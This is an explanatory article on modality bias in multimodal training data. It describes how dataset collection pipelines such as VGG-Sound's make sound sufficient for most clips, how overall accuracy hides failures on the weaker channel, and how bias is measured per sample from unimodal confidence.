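# Modality bias in multimodal training data: how one dominant input channel can hide failures of the weaker one

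## What is modality bias, and how can a good overall score hide it?

In multimodal learning, a model receives several kinds of input at once, such as the frames and soundtrack of a video, and makes one prediction from them. Each kind of input is called a modality, or channel. A dataset has modality bias when one modality is enough to predict the right answer for most of its samples. A model can score well on such data while learning very little from the other modality, and a single accuracy figure barely shows the gap. The problem occurs with images and text, speech and transcripts, and sound and video. It is fairly easy to see in audiovisual classification, where a model names the event in a short video, because a person can mute the clip or cover the screen and check what they can still recognize.

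### One clip, two channels

Take a ten-second video of a dog barking in a garden, with the label "dog barking" from a fixed list of classes. VGG-Sound, a collection of some 200,000 YouTube clips, has 309 classes, and Zverev, Wiedemer and colleagues (2025), in *VGGSounder*, found both "dog barking" and "dog bow-wow" among them. The frames are one modality and the soundtrack is the other. An encoder, normally a deep neural network, turns a modality into a list of numbers called features. A classifier turns the features into one score per class, and a function called softmax turns the scores into positive numbers that add up to one:

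$$p(y \mid x) = \frac{\exp(f_y(x))}{\sum_j \exp(f_j(x))}$$

Here $f_j(x)$ is the score of class $j$ for the clip $x$. Suppose there are only three classes, with scores of 3 for dog barking, 1 for cat meowing and 0 for car horn. Softmax converts these scores to 0.84, 0.11 and 0.04, so the model's confidence in "dog barking" is 0.84. A model can be just as confident in a wrong class. Training adjusts the network to reduce a loss, usually the negative natural logarithm of the confidence in the true label. If the true label is "dog barking", the loss for this clip is 0.17, compared with 2.3 if the confidence were 0.1.

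A unimodal model has one encoder and works on one modality only, in training and in testing. An audio model for the dog clip never receives the frames. The commonest simple way to use both channels is late fusion: each modality has its own encoder, and the two sets of features meet only near the end, for instance laid end to end in front of a shared classifier. Joint training means that one loss, computed from the combined prediction, adjusts both encoders together. Wang, Tran and Feiszli (2019), in *What Makes Training Multi-modal Classification Networks Hard?*, write that loss as

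$$\mathcal{L}\big(\mathcal{C}(\varphi_a \oplus \varphi_v),\, y\big)$$

where $\varphi_a$ and $\varphi_v$ are the audio and visual encoders, $\oplus$ is the fusion and $\mathcal{C}$ the classifier. They point out that a joint network contains every unimodal solution, since the classifier need only mute the features of the other channel. In theory, then, it should never do worse than the best unimodal model (in their experiments it often did). The same argument has a less welcome side. Nothing in this loss stops the network from becoming, in effect, an audio model with an idle visual encoder attached.

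### Bias in the data, imbalance in the model

A trained model has modality imbalance when it relies on one modality and has learned the other poorly. Modality bias is a property of the clips in a dataset, so it exists before anyone trains a multimodal network on them.

*Balanced Audiovisual Dataset for Imbalance Analysis* (Xia, Zhao and colleagues, 2023) distinguishes the terms in roughly this way, but many other papers do not. *On Modality Bias Recognition and Reduction* (Guo, Nie and colleagues, 2022) uses "modality bias" to mean a fault in the model, where one or a few modalities dominate training. *MLLMs are Deeply Affected by Modality Bias* (Zheng, Liao and colleagues, 2025) also defines it by what happens during learning and lists dataset imbalance among its causes, but calls its measure of the bias the "modality imbalance ratio". Across the three papers, the same phrase refers to both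 a cause and its effect.

Dataset bias and model imbalance are also hard to separate in practice, because biased data tend to produce imbalanced models and the tools that measure a dataset's bias are themselves models. *Multi-modal Data Spectrum* (Madaan, Muhunthan and colleagues, 2025) notes that dependence on a modality is a function of both the data and the model that interprets them, and it takes a majority vote among several models to reduce the effect of any one model's quirks. A small image network may misclassify a frame that a better one classifies correctly, so "enough to predict the label" always means enough for some kind of model. Likewise, the dominant modality is the channel from which a given kind of model predicts a dataset's labels better, and the weaker modality is the one from which it predicts them worse.

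Imbalance can arise even without a biased dataset. *Modality Competition* (Huang, Lin and colleagues, 2022) proved, for a simplified kind of data and a small late-fusion network, that joint training can leave one encoder without useful features, and that the random starting weights help determine which one. Measuring imbalance in a trained model is also not enough to identify its cause. *Probe-Guided Gradient Balancing for Multimodal Learning* (2026) reports a "utilization gap", the difference in accuracy between simple classifiers attached to each encoder of a trained model. The gap is high for both CREMA-D, a dataset for recognising emotions from face and voice, and CMU-MOSI, a dataset of opinion videos with transcripts. The paper attributes the gap on CREMA-D to the dominance of audio. On CMU-MOSI, text is sufficient, as text-only models come within about one percentage point of multimodal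 ones.

### Four kinds of sample

Since bias concerns most samples, it helps to ask what a single sample requires. The dog example can illustrate all four possibilities.

| What is enough | The clip | Technical name |
|---|---|---|
| Either channel | The dog barks in full view, with clear sound | Redundant |
| Sound only | The dog barks behind a closed door | Unique to sound |
| Vision only | The dog barks in full view, but music has replaced the soundtrack | Unique to vision |
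| Both together | A dog is visible and a bark is audible; the question is whether this dog made it | Synergistic |

The last clip needs a different label from the others because a viewer has to match the jaw's movement with the timing of the sound.

The technical names come from partial information decomposition, a branch of information theory that *Quantifying & Modeling Multimodal Interactions* (Liang, Cheng and colleagues, 2023) brought into multimodal learning. It splits the information that two inputs carry about a label into four amounts, measured in bits: redundancy, the information unique to each input, and synergy. A simple example of synergy is a label that equals 1 exactly when two random bits differ. Neither bit alone gives any information about the label, but together they determine it, so the decomposition gives one bit of synergy and zero for the other three amounts. A more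 natural example is sarcasm conveyed by a smiling face and a sour tone of voice.

These amounts are averages over a whole dataset, and Yang, Wei and colleagues (2026) argue in *Information-Theoretic Decomposition for Multimodal Interaction Learning* that the average hides how much samples differ. Zhang, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *Are Multimodal Benchmarks Really Useful?*, looked at individual questions. For 1,000 questions from each of three image-and-text benchmarks, human annotators determined whether a person could answer from the image alone, from the text alone, from either, or only from the two combined.

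The closest equivalent for sound and video comes from Zverev and colleagues, who had people re-annotate the VGG-Sound test set and mark every label as audible, visible or both. More than a quarter of the labels were audible but not visible, and only a tiny fraction were visible but not audible, which fits Xia and colleagues' description of VGG-Sound as a sound-oriented dataset. However, a sound marked as audible, such as a faint bark under traffic noise, may still not be clear enough for a model to identify it reliably.

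Redundant clips, where either channel suffices, add to the bias because a model can handle them by sound alone and doesn't need to learn from the frames. In a hypothetical dataset of 100 clips, 30 might be redundant, 60 might need only sound, 8 only vision, and 2 both. Sound would then be enough for 90 of the clips and vision for 38.

### How 74% can conceal 20%

Suppose those 100 clips are a test set, and a model correctly answers 80% of the 90 clips that can be solved from sound and 20% of the 10 that need vision (the numbers are invented). Its overall score is 74%, from 72 plus 2 correct answers, which doesn't look alarming even though the model fails on most of the clips that need vision.

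Suppose a developer then repairs the fault completely, so that the model does as well on the 10 clips as on the rest. It now gets 8 of them right, and the overall score rises to 80%. Accuracy on the weak group has quadrupled, but the group is only a tenth of the test set, so its 60-point improvement adds just 6 points to the total. The developer could have gained the same 6 points without changing the visual side, by raising accuracy on the sound-solvable clips from 80% to a little under 87%. Someone comparing the two versions by overall score alone would have no reason to prefer the first. If accuracy on the sound-solvable clips stays at 80%, the overall score can only range from 72%, when the model gets all 10 clips wrong, to 82%, when it gets them all right.

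A bigger test set makes the overall score more precise, but the weak group still counts for only one tenth of it. With 100 clips, the standard error of a 74% score is about 4.4 points, nearly as large as the whole effect of the repair. With 15,446 clips, the size of the VGG-Sound test set, the standard error is about a third of a point.

A real case from medicine has the same arithmetic, although it involves only one modality. *Hidden Stratification Causes Clinically Meaningful Failures in Machine Learning for Medical Imaging* (Oakden-Rayner, Carneiro and colleagues, 2019) examined a model that detects pneumothorax, a collapsed lung, on chest X-rays. The model's overall AUC was 0.87. AUC is the probability that a model ranks a random positive case above a random negative one, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. But 80% of the positive cases in the test set already had a chest drain, a tube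 that treats the condition and is easy to spot on the image. The AUC was 0.94 on those cases and 0.77 on the smaller group without a drain, the untreated patients for whom a missed diagnosis can be fatal.

### Why a test set from the same source does not expose the fault

Researchers usually test a model by splitting one collection at random into a training part and a test part. Statisticians call the two parts independent and identically distributed (i.i.d.). If nine tenths of the training clips can be labeled correctly from sound alone, so can about nine tenths of the test clips, and a model that learned to rely on sound in training will also do well on the test.

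In a toy example from *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks*, Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues (2020) trained a small network to tell pictures of stars from pictures of moons. In the training pictures, the stars were always at the top right or bottom left, and the moons at the top left or bottom right. At least three rules solve this task, based on the object's shape, the number of white pixels (the moons are smaller), or the position. All three also work on an i.i.d. test, so a high score doesn't show which one the network learned. When the researchers moved the objects to other positions, accuracy fell to chance, which showed that the network had learned position. Similarly, "it sounds like a dog" and "it looks and sounds like a dog" both give the right answer for the barking dog in full view.

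Guo and colleagues ran a similar check on handwritten digits whose colour was correlated with the digit. They treated colour and shape as two modalities, which is a looser use of "modality" than most. Three networks scored about 99% when the test digits kept the training colour scheme, but between 40% and 57% when the scheme changed. Guessing among ten digits would score about 10%, so the networks had learned something about shape, but far less than one would infer from the 99% score.

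The single total cannot reveal the fault, but the i.i.d. test set does contain the 10 difficult clips, and a researcher who knows which ones they are can score them separately and find the 20%. Separate scoring also needs enough clips of the rare kind, and a source that seldom produces them will not supply many for testing either. Here, the 20% represents only two of the 10 clips.

### When it matters in use

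If the clips a model receives in use have the same mixture as the test set, 74% is an accurate forecast and the fault does little harm. But if half of the clips required vision, the same model would get 50% right, and fixing the fault would add 30 points instead of 6.

Bad sound is the most common way for this to happen. When a microphone fails or wind drowns out the bark, a model that could have used either channel has to rely on vision. Ishikawa, Manabe and colleagues (2025), in *Listening without Looking*, tested this on LAVCap, a video-captioning model, after training it on a dataset whose captions mostly describe sounds. Its score on CIDEr, which measures agreement with captions written by people, was 0.81 with both channels intact, 0.67 with a blank white image in place of the picture, and 0.33 with silence in place of the soundtrack. Some of that difference comes from the metric, since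 the reference captions describe sounds too and no model can describe a sound from a silent clip with much certainty. But the researchers also found that captions written without sound missed fine visual details that were still in the picture.

A clip's sound can also be misleading. About 40% of the clips that Zverev and colleagues re-annotated contain background music, a voice-over, still images or a combination of these. Ten of the eleven models they tested did worse on clips with background music than on clips without it, even when the frames were available. If a pop song plays over a dog's barking, a model that depends on its audio encoder gets misleading evidence and has little other information to use.

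The picture can also be the dominant channel. *Some Modalities are More Equal Than Others* (2025) describes tests on videos whose soundtracks did not match the picture. Two of the models, Gemini 2.0 Flash-Lite and PandaGPT, answered questions about the picture almost as well as they did with matching soundtracks, but their accuracy on questions about the sound fell to between 1% and 4%. Ordinary videos would seldom reveal this failure because their picture and sound normally agree, so *Do Audio-Visual Large Language Models Really See and Hear?* (2026) recommends testing with deliberately mismatched pairs.

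## How does collecting data for one task make one channel sufficient?

Audiovisual datasets often start with a narrower purpose, such as recognising sounds or naming human actions, and their makers choose labels and clips to suit it. *VGG-Sound* (Chen, Xie and colleagues, 2020) helps show the effect of these choices because it reports how many classes and videos remained after each of four stages of collection. Chen, Xie and colleagues wanted a large audio dataset for training and testing sound-recognition models. They also expected it to suit work on sound and vision together, but every baseline model in the paper uses only the soundtrack.

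| Stage | Main step | Classes left | Videos left |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | List sound classes and search YouTube for them | 600 | 1 million |
| 2 | Check the frames with image classifiers | 470 | 550,000 |
| 3 | Reject clips with the wrong kind of sound | 390 | 260,000 |
| 4 | Filter out remaining errors, mostly by sound | 309 | 200,000 |

### From a million videos to 200,000

The team drew on the categories of existing audio datasets for its initial list of 600 classes, but included only sounds that one could predict reasonably well from images. It accepted "electric guitar" because one can usually see that someone is playing a guitar, but rejected "happy song" as too abstract. Searches for the class names, with synonyms and translations, then produced over a million videos.

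In the second stage, the team ran ready-made image classifiers over the frames to find the source of each sound. For "cat meowing", they could use a classifier for cats. About half of the classes had no direct match, so the team used word embeddings (lists of numbers that represent the meanings of words) to find the 20 image categories closest to each sound. The categories for "hail" included nature reserves and thunderstorms. The team then centred ten-second clips on up to ten of the highest-scoring frames in each video, using only frames that scored above 0.2.

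A video can show a silent dog while a narrator talks over the picture. In the third stage, the team therefore trained an audio classifier to separate speech, music and everything else. A "dog barking" clip was rejected if it contained speech or music, while a "playing bass guitar" clip was allowed to contain music but not speech. The team used this classifier only to reject wrong sounds, and warned that using one to select the right sounds would risk losing clips that were correct but difficult.

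In the fourth stage, the team took that risk. They checked 20 clips per class by hand and dropped the classes in which fewer than half were right. They then split the clips of each remaining class in two, trained an audio classifier on one half and used it to predict the labels of the other. They did this twice, so that every clip had two predictions, and kept the clips whose label was among the top three in the combined result. To recover some difficult clips, they searched the rejected ones for frames that resembled those they had kept. Finally, they trained a new audio classifier on the easy and difficult clips together and used it to retrieve more.

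### Where sound gains its advantage

The top-three rule favours clips that a model can identify by sound alone. As an invented example, suppose that 1,000 "dog barking" clips reach this step, 700 with a clear bark and 300 with a bark partly masked by traffic noise. The classifiers rank the right label in their top three for 90% of the clear clips and 40% of the noisy ones. The rule then keeps 630 clear clips and 120 noisy ones, which raises the share of clear clips from 70% to 84%. If the search by appearance recovers half of the rejected clips of each kind, the share falls to 76%. The visual search reduces the bias, but it would have to recover every rejected clip to remove it.

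There is a limit to how much this rule could have changed the real dataset, because the whole fourth stage removed about 60,000 of 260,000 videos, and some of those belonged to the 81 classes that disappeared. Chen and colleagues do not report how many clips the top-three rule rejected or how many the visual search brought back, so the shift in VGG-Sound can't be calculated as it was in the invented example.

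The choice of labels probably matters more, because it affects every clip. VGG-Sound has separate classes for "cat meowing" and "cat caterwauling". A listener can tell the two apart, but a visual model that sees a cat with its mouth open can only guess between them. The rule that classes must be predictable from images counteracts this problem, but the image check in the second stage was often loose. A thunderstorm could pass as visual evidence of hail, whereas an audio classifier had to rank "hail" itself in its top three among more than 300 classes.

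The soundtrack is still not sufficient for every clip. The best audio network that Chen and colleagues trained on the finished dataset ranked the correct label first for 51% of the test clips and in its top five for 76%. The test clips had passed through the same pipeline as the training clips, so accuracy would presumably have been lower on a test set with fewer easily recognisable sounds.

### What people found in the test set

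Zverev and colleagues used human annotators to check the pipeline when they re-annotated the test set as VGGSounder. Four computer vision researchers first labelled 417 clips, enough to cover every class at least once. Several models and fixed rules then generated an average of 30 candidate labels per clip for the whole test set. Workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks, marked whether each candidate label was audible, visible, both or neither, and could add missing labels.

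Each batch of 20 clips included two that the experts had already labelled, and the researchers rejected batches that agreed too poorly with the experts. At least three people reviewed every clip, and a statistical method combined their answers, giving less weight to annotators who seemed unreliable. Volunteers with a computer science background then corrected 3,616 clips that still had many errors. The final labels reached an F1 score of 0.68 against the expert set, on a measure that accounts for both missed and spurious labels and equals 1 for perfect agreement. VGGSounder therefore still has a fair amount of label noise.

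Zverev and colleagues state in their main text that 48.43% of the original test clips have misaligned modalities, which would mean that the labelled event is missing from either the picture or the soundtrack. In their appendix, the same percentage also covers clips that simply have a wrong label. One expert produced the figure by reviewing the whole test set. Four experts labelled 417 clips, and in 102 of these (24%) the original label was absent from both channels. If that share held for the whole test set, wrong labels would account for about half of the 48.43%.

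Far more of VGGSounder's labels are audible but not visible than the reverse. Some of this imbalance comes from the re-annotation rather than the original pipeline, because the counts include newly added labels, and annotators always received suggestions for common background sounds such as wind, speech and birdsong, which often have no visible source. The many clips with background music or a voice-over are harder to explain this way, since the third stage of collection was supposed to catch unwanted speech and music.

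Until then, researchers had widely assumed that sound and picture matched in VGG-Sound. For *Auto-ACD*, a collection of audio captions built from AudioSet and VGG-Sound, Sun, Wu and colleagues (2024) removed about 400,000 AudioSet videos, using the videos' labels and a test of whether picture and sound were synchronised. They left VGG-Sound unfiltered because they trusted its pipeline. Zverev and colleagues re-annotated only VGG-Sound's test clips, but they think the training clips most likely have the same problems.

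In tests on VGGSounder, models fine-tuned on VGG-Sound generally did better with sound alone than with vision alone, while most general-purpose models did better with vision alone. Extra audible labels therefore don't make sound dominant for every model.

### What other annotators saw and heard

Google built AudioSet for the recognition of sounds, and Gemmeke, Ellis and colleagues, in *Audio Set*, describe a first release of nearly 1.8 million YouTube segments. Kinetics-Sound is a set of 19,000 clips that Arandjelović and Zisserman (2017), in *Look, Listen and Learn*, selected from Kinetics, a larger dataset of human actions. For AudioCaps, Kim, Kim and colleagues (2019), in *AudioCaps*, collected about 46,000 written descriptions of sounds in AudioSet clips. The people who labelled these datasets had access to different channels:

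| Dataset | Annotators saw | Annotators heard | Their task |
|---|---|---|---|
| AudioSet | The video | The soundtrack | Mark whether each proposed sound is present |
| Kinetics-Sound | The video | Nothing | Decide whether a person can be seen doing the action |
| AudioCaps | Word hints, with the video as a last resort | The soundtrack | Describe the sound in one sentence |

AudioSet's annotators saw the video as well as hearing the sound. Gemmeke and colleagues tried presenting the sound alone, but raters found the task far more difficult. Google's website for the dataset mentions only that annotators verified the sounds "they heard", which could suggest that they had no picture.

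AudioSet is biased toward sound mainly because of its categories. Gemmeke and colleagues merged any that a typical listener couldn't reliably tell apart, and ideally wanted each one to be distinguishable by sound alone. "Thump" was acceptable, but "bare foot stamping on a wooden floor" was not, because a listener would need to see the foot and the floor. They set no similar requirement for vision. Sound isn't always enough to determine AudioSet's labels, though. A rater who sees a bus may mark "bus" even when the engine could be that of any heavy vehicle.

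Kay, Carreira and colleagues (2017) had the opposite priority in *The Kinetics Human Action Video Dataset*. They withheld the soundtrack from their workers to make sure that each clip could be classified from its visual content alone. At least three workers had to confirm that they could see the action in a clip. Before this step, image classifiers found the moments in each video that were likely to show the action. Afterwards, a visual action classifier ranked the clips by confidence so that the team could focus its final manual clean-up on the lowest-ranked ones. VGG-Sound used an audio classifier in a similar role, but it removed clips automatically.

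Sound became relevant only when Arandjelović and Zisserman chose 34 Kinetics classes that might be both visible and audible, such as playing the violin, mowing a lawn and bowling. They chose whole classes and inherited the labels of the clips. As they acknowledge, loud music often accompanies the bowling, and some videos of people shovelling snow have a music track with no connection to the picture. A person should be able to label nearly all of these clips with the sound off, though a small image network may not. (Later papers may use fewer than 34 classes because Kinetics has since dropped some of them, according to *Audiovisual SlowFast Networks for Video Recognition* (2020).)

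AudioCaps added its own preference for sound to AudioSet's. Kim and colleagues discarded categories that people could not identify without seeing the video, such as "inside, small room". They also discarded all music categories, because an untrained person can hardly tell a guitar from a banjo by ear. They gave their workers AudioSet's labels as hints and told them not to describe anything in the video that they couldn't hear.

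Kim and colleagues then compared AudioCaps with MSR-VTT, a video dataset whose captions are based mainly on the picture. On AudioCaps, their best audio-only model in this comparison had a CIDEr score of 50.9, against 42.7 for a video-only model. (These scores are on a scale 100 times that of the CIDEr scores quoted earlier.) On MSR-VTT, the audio-only model scored 26.1 and the video-only model 36.8. The audio and video networks differ in design and pretraining data, so the size of either gap is weak evidence about the datasets. But a difference in networks would not easily explain why the order reversed when the captions changed. Ishikawa and colleagues suspect that AudioCaps' emphasis on sound also partly explains why the captioning model LAVCap relied so heavily on the soundtrack.

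### One set of videos, two sets of labels

VGG-Sound and Kinetics contain different videos and different kinds of labels, so it is difficult to separate their effects. *EPIC-SOUNDS* (Huh, Chalk and colleagues, 2023) kept the videos the same. Huh and colleagues took 100 hours of recordings from home kitchens that already had labels based on the picture, and asked new annotators to label them by ear. The annotators received the soundtrack, a plot of its waveform and one still frame for context. They did not see the moving picture, so that it would not influence where they marked the start and end of a sound.

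The two sets of labels differ in timing and detail. In the visual labels, closing a bin can begin when a hand grasps the lid, while in the audio labels it begins when the lid slams. The visual labels combine 97 verbs with 300 nouns, while the audio labels have 44 classes. Washing a carrot and washing a tomato are separate visual actions, but a model that receives only sound can't tell which vegetable is being washed, however good its encoder is. The audio labels don't require that distinction, so the same soundtrack can be sufficient for them and insufficient for the visual labels.

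Huh and colleagues also filtered some of the sounds by whether people could identify them. For a collision between objects, annotators first named the materials from the sound, such as metal on wood, and then watched the video to check. A collision sound entered the 44 classes only if the materials named by ear matched the video. Annotators chose "can't tell" about 10,000 times, and those sounds did not qualify. The filter made the labels more accurate, but it also kept only collisions that somebody had already identified by ear, the same side effect as VGG-Sound's top-three rule.

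### When the question gives away the answer

In visual question answering, a model receives two modalities, a picture and a written question about it. The wording of the question is sometimes enough to predict the answer. This can happen even if nobody selects examples with a classifier or restricts what the annotators can perceive.

One cause is that people who write questions while looking at a picture tend to ask about what is in it. They are more likely to ask "Is there a dog?" when the picture shows a dog, so "yes" is a good guess. If the answer to 80% of such questions in a dataset is "yes", a model can get 80% of them right by always answering "yes", without using the picture. Facts about the world can also make the picture unnecessary. A model that has learned that bananas are usually yellow can often answer a question about a banana's colour from the words alone.

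Researchers call these patterns language priors, and they were a well-known problem in early visual question answering datasets. Yu, Wu and colleagues (2022) tried to avoid them in *PACS*, a dataset of questions about the physical properties of objects in videos. Each question compares two objects, for instance by asking which would break if someone dropped it, and the answer is always one of the two. The team used each of the 1,377 questions with about 11 pairs of objects on average, so the same question can have different answers depending on the pair.

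Yu and colleagues also tried to select clips for which a single image was not enough. Annotators named the materials of an object from a still frame and rated their confidence, then repeated this with the full video and its sound. The team discarded the clip if the answers stayed the same and the annotators' confidence did not rise. This is almost the reverse of VGG-Sound's top-three rule, since it removes clips that are easy to identify from limited input. However, the extra information could have come from the movement in the video, so a clip that passed this test may not require a model to use the sound.

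## How is the bias measured for each sample from unimodal confidence?

A collection of 200,000 clips is too large to sort by hand into those that need sound and those that need vision, so Xia and colleagues use models. They train an audio model and a visual model separately on the same labelled clips, then compare the probability each model assigns to a clip's true label. If the audio model assigns a much higher probability, the clip counts as favouring sound.

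### From training runs to a score

A network trains in epochs, each of which is one pass through the training data. Its weights change along the way, so the probability it gives to a clip's true label changes too. The unimodal confidence of a clip is the average of these probabilities:

$$\hat{u}_i^{m} = \frac{1}{E_m} \sum_{e=1}^{E_m} p^{m}_{\theta(e)}\left(y_i \mid x_i^{m}\right)$$

Here $i$ is the clip number and $m$ is the modality, either $a$ for audio or $v$ for visual. The clip's input in that modality is $x_i^m$, and its true label is $y_i$. The model for modality $m$ trains for $E_m$ epochs and has weights $\theta(e)$ at epoch $e$, and $p$ is its softmax probability. The formula uses only the probability of the true label. If an audio model gives 0.9 to "cat meowing" and 0.05 to "dog barking" for a clip of a barking dog, the formula uses the 0.05.

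For their audiovisual datasets, Xia and colleagues used ResNet-18, a fairly small image network, for both channels. The audio model received a spectrogram, a plot of the sound's frequencies over time that can be processed as an image. The visual model received frames picked at random from video sampled once per second. They stopped training each model just before it began to overfit, judging by its performance on separate validation clips, so the two models can train for different numbers of epochs.

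Suppose the audio and visual models each train for three epochs. For one clip of a barking dog, the audio model's probability for the true label is 0.5, 0.7 and 0.9 over the three epochs, and the visual model's is 0.1, 0.2 and 0.3. Averaging these gives an audio confidence of 0.70 and a visual confidence of 0.20. The modality discrepancy is the difference between them, 0.50.

The basic split depends only on which confidence is higher. A clip with $\hat{u}_i^a > \hat{u}_i^v$ goes into the audio-preferred subset, and one with $\hat{u}_i^v > \hat{u}_i^a$ into the visual-preferred subset. To isolate the clearer cases, Xia and colleagues add a threshold $T$. A clip then counts as audio-dominated only if

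$$\hat{u}_i^{a} - \hat{u}_i^{v} > T$$

and as visual-dominated if the reverse difference exceeds $T$. They used thresholds of 0, 0.2 and 0.4. The dog clip, with its discrepancy of 0.50, remains audio-dominated at all three.

The basic split also labels a clip audio-preferred if its confidences are 0.95 for audio and 0.85 for vision, although its frames alone are probably enough to classify it. A clip with 0.03 and 0.02 gets the same label, although neither channel is much use. Setting $T = 0.2$ excludes both clips. Without this threshold, the split shows only which channel works better for a clip, not whether either is enough on its own. Even if 90% of the clips in a dataset are audio-preferred, a visual model may still be able to classify many of them.

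Xia and colleagues give each model's accuracy on the whole test set and on the two subsets. Since the overall accuracy is an average weighted by subset size, the subset sizes can be calculated from these numbers. On Kinetics-Sound, both unimodal models' accuracies give a figure of about 88% for the share of test clips that are audio-preferred. On VGG-Sound, the audio model's accuracies give 88% and the visual model's give 84%. These two figures should match, so at least one of the published accuracies is probably slightly off, but audio-preferred clips are a clear majority either way.

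### The four corners of the grid

To show a whole dataset at once, Xia and colleagues plot audio confidence against visual confidence. They divide each axis into steps of 0.01 and colour each cell of the resulting 100-by-100 grid by the share of clips in it. Clips on the diagonal have equal confidence in both channels, and the discrepancy grows with distance from it. In a balanced dataset, the clips would spread about evenly on both sides of the diagonal.

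| Audio confidence | Visual confidence | Usual reading | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| High | High | Either channel is enough | A dog barks in full view |
| High | Low | Sound is enough | Thunder, which is hard to recognise from frames |
| Low | High | Vision is enough | A car on a street full of other noise |
| Low | Low | Neither model learned the label | Several possible causes |

The last corner is the hardest to interpret because a clip can land there for different reasons. The clip may be noisy, with a dark picture and a muffled soundtrack. Its label may be wrong, and if the labelled event is in neither the picture nor the soundtrack, no encoder could correctly infer it from either. The clip may also need both channels, as in the earlier example where the task is to decide whether the visible dog made the bark. Two good unimodal models will both do badly on that clip, even though its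 label is correct and its recording is clear.

Unimodal confidence can't separate these cases, because neither model ever receives both channels. A joint model may help. Xia and colleagues found some clips that multimodal models classified correctly and unimodal models did not, and clips that need both channels should be among them. But a joint model could also succeed by adding up two faint clues, each of which points weakly to the right label. Somebody has to watch the clip to find out whether its label is wrong. (Shapley values, which divide a joint model's performance among its inputs, start from the combination instead.)

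What counts as low confidence also depends on the number of classes. With 309 equally common classes, a model that guesses gives each class about 0.003. With two classes, it gives each 0.5, so clips for a yes-or-no question that requires both channels would fall near the centre of the grid, at 0.5 on each axis, and look moderately easy.

Overlapping classes also push clips toward the middle. VGG-Sound has separate classes for "timpani" and "tympani", two spellings of the same drum. If the two labels are equally common and nothing else distinguishes their clips, the best a model can do is split its probability between them, so even a clear clip will have a confidence of about 0.5 in both channels. Zverev and colleagues also found clips that contain unrelated classes, such as a braying donkey and somebody playing the violin. Softmax probabilities sum to 1, so a visual model that correctly recognises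 the violin will have low confidence in a "donkey" label.

### Dataset cartography

Xia and colleagues adapted their score from two methods for measuring how difficult an example is for a model with one kind of input. Swayamdipta, Schwartz and colleagues (2020), in *Dataset Cartography*, proposed the average over epochs. They worked with text, and recorded two numbers for each training example:

$$c_i = \frac{q_{i,1} + q_{i,2} + \dots + q_{i,E}}{E}, \qquad s_i = \sqrt{\frac{(q_{i,1} - c_i)^2 + \dots + (q_{i,E} - c_i)^2}{E}}$$

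Here $q_{i,e}$ is the probability that the model gives to the true label of example $i$ after epoch $e$, and $E$ is the number of epochs. The confidence is $c_i$, and the variability, $s_i$, is the standard deviation of the same probabilities. The two numbers are each example's coordinates on a map. Examples with high confidence and low variability are easy to learn, those with low confidence and low variability are hard to learn, and those with high variability are ambiguous for the model. Xia and colleagues compute only the confidence, once per modality.

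Swayamdipta and colleagues also tested whether low confidence indicates wrong labels. They flipped the labels of easy examples making up 1% of the training data in WinoGrande, a dataset where a model must choose which of two options fits the blank in a sentence. After retraining, the confidence of these examples fell. They then trained a simple classifier to detect flipped labels from confidence alone and ran it on the original data, where it flagged 31 of about 40,000 examples. On SNLI, whose labels mark whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither, a similar classifier flagged about 15,000 of more than 500,000.

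Two of the researchers then relabelled 50 flagged and 50 unflagged examples from each dataset, without seeing the original labels or the classifier's predictions. In WinoGrande, 67% of the flagged examples were mislabelled or ambiguous, compared with 13% of the others. In SNLI, the figures were 76% and 4%. One hard-to-learn SNLI example paired pedestrians walking down a street with the claim that they were outside, and was labelled a contradiction. The low end of the scale is therefore a good place to search for errors, but a quarter to a third of the flagged examples were neither mislabelled nor ambiguous. Deleting every clip in the low corner of an audiovisual grid would probably remove some good clips too, including ones that need both channels.

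### Pointwise usable information

The other forerunner measures how much an input helps compared with having no input at all. Ethayarajh, Choi and Swayamdipta (2021), in *Understanding Dataset Difficulty with V-Usable Information*, define the pointwise $\mathcal{V}$-information, or PVI, of an input $x$ with label $y$ as

$$\mathrm{PVI}(x \to y) = -\log_2 g[\varnothing](y) + \log_2 g'[x](y)$$

$\mathcal{V}$ is the family of models, for example all the networks that training a given architecture can produce. The model $g'$ is trained on the real inputs. The model $g$ is trained on the same labels but with an empty input, $\varnothing$, so it can learn only how common each label is. PVI is how much the real input raises the log-probability of the true label, in bits. It is negative when the input lowers that probability, which can happen if the label is wrong.

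This determines what counts as a low confidence. With 309 equally common classes, the empty-input model gives each label a probability of 1/309. A visual confidence of 0.2 corresponds to about 5.9 bits and an audio confidence of 0.7 to about 7.8 bits, so the frames provide strong evidence for the true label even though the clip is audio-dominated. With two equally common classes, a confidence of 0.7 corresponds to 0.5 bits, and a confidence of 0.2 corresponds to −1.3 bits, which is evidence against the true label.

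The empty-input model doesn't change which channel comes out ahead, at least if both channels share it. When one subtracts the visual PVI from the audio PVI, its term cancels and leaves

$$\log_2 \frac{p^a(y)}{p^v(y)}$$

where $p^a$ and $p^v$ are the probabilities from the trained audio and visual models. This is positive whenever the audio probability is higher. The size of the gap can change a lot, however. Confidences of 0.95 and 0.55 differ by 0.40, as do confidences of 0.41 and 0.01, but the gap is about 0.8 bits for the first pair and 5.4 bits for the second. A threshold in bits would thus select different clips from a threshold in probability.

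Ethayarajh and colleagues compute PVI on examples the models have not trained on, using one trained version of each model instead of averaging over epochs. Their experiments all use text, but they propose extending the method to images and sound.

Ethayarajh and colleagues also compared versions of the same text with some of the information removed, for instance by shuffling the words. Shuffling lowered the average PVI on SNLI, as expected, but raised it for one example about children playing around a pole. Each version of the input has its own model, which is trained to fit the data as a whole and may do unusually well or badly on any single example. The researchers therefore conclude that one can compare different examples on the same attribute, but not different attributes of the same example. This warning applies directly to the split by modality, which compares the audio and visual confidence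 of the same clip.

The warning applies less to the grid as a whole than to the label on any one clip. If audio confidence is higher for 88% of the clips, chance differences in how the models fit the data are unlikely to explain the pattern. But a single clip with confidences of 0.52 and 0.48 could easily have ended up in the other subset.

### Speed and information in one average

An average over epochs depends on both how well and how early a model learns a clip. Suppose the visual model gives a clip's true label probabilities of 0.05, 0.10 and 0.95 over three epochs, while the audio model gives it 0.6 at every epoch. The visual average is 0.37, so the clip is classed as audio-preferred, and as audio-dominated even at $T = 0.2$. Yet by the end of training, the visual model is much more confident in the true label than the audio model. If the split is meant to show which channel contains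 enough information, it puts this clip in the wrong subset.

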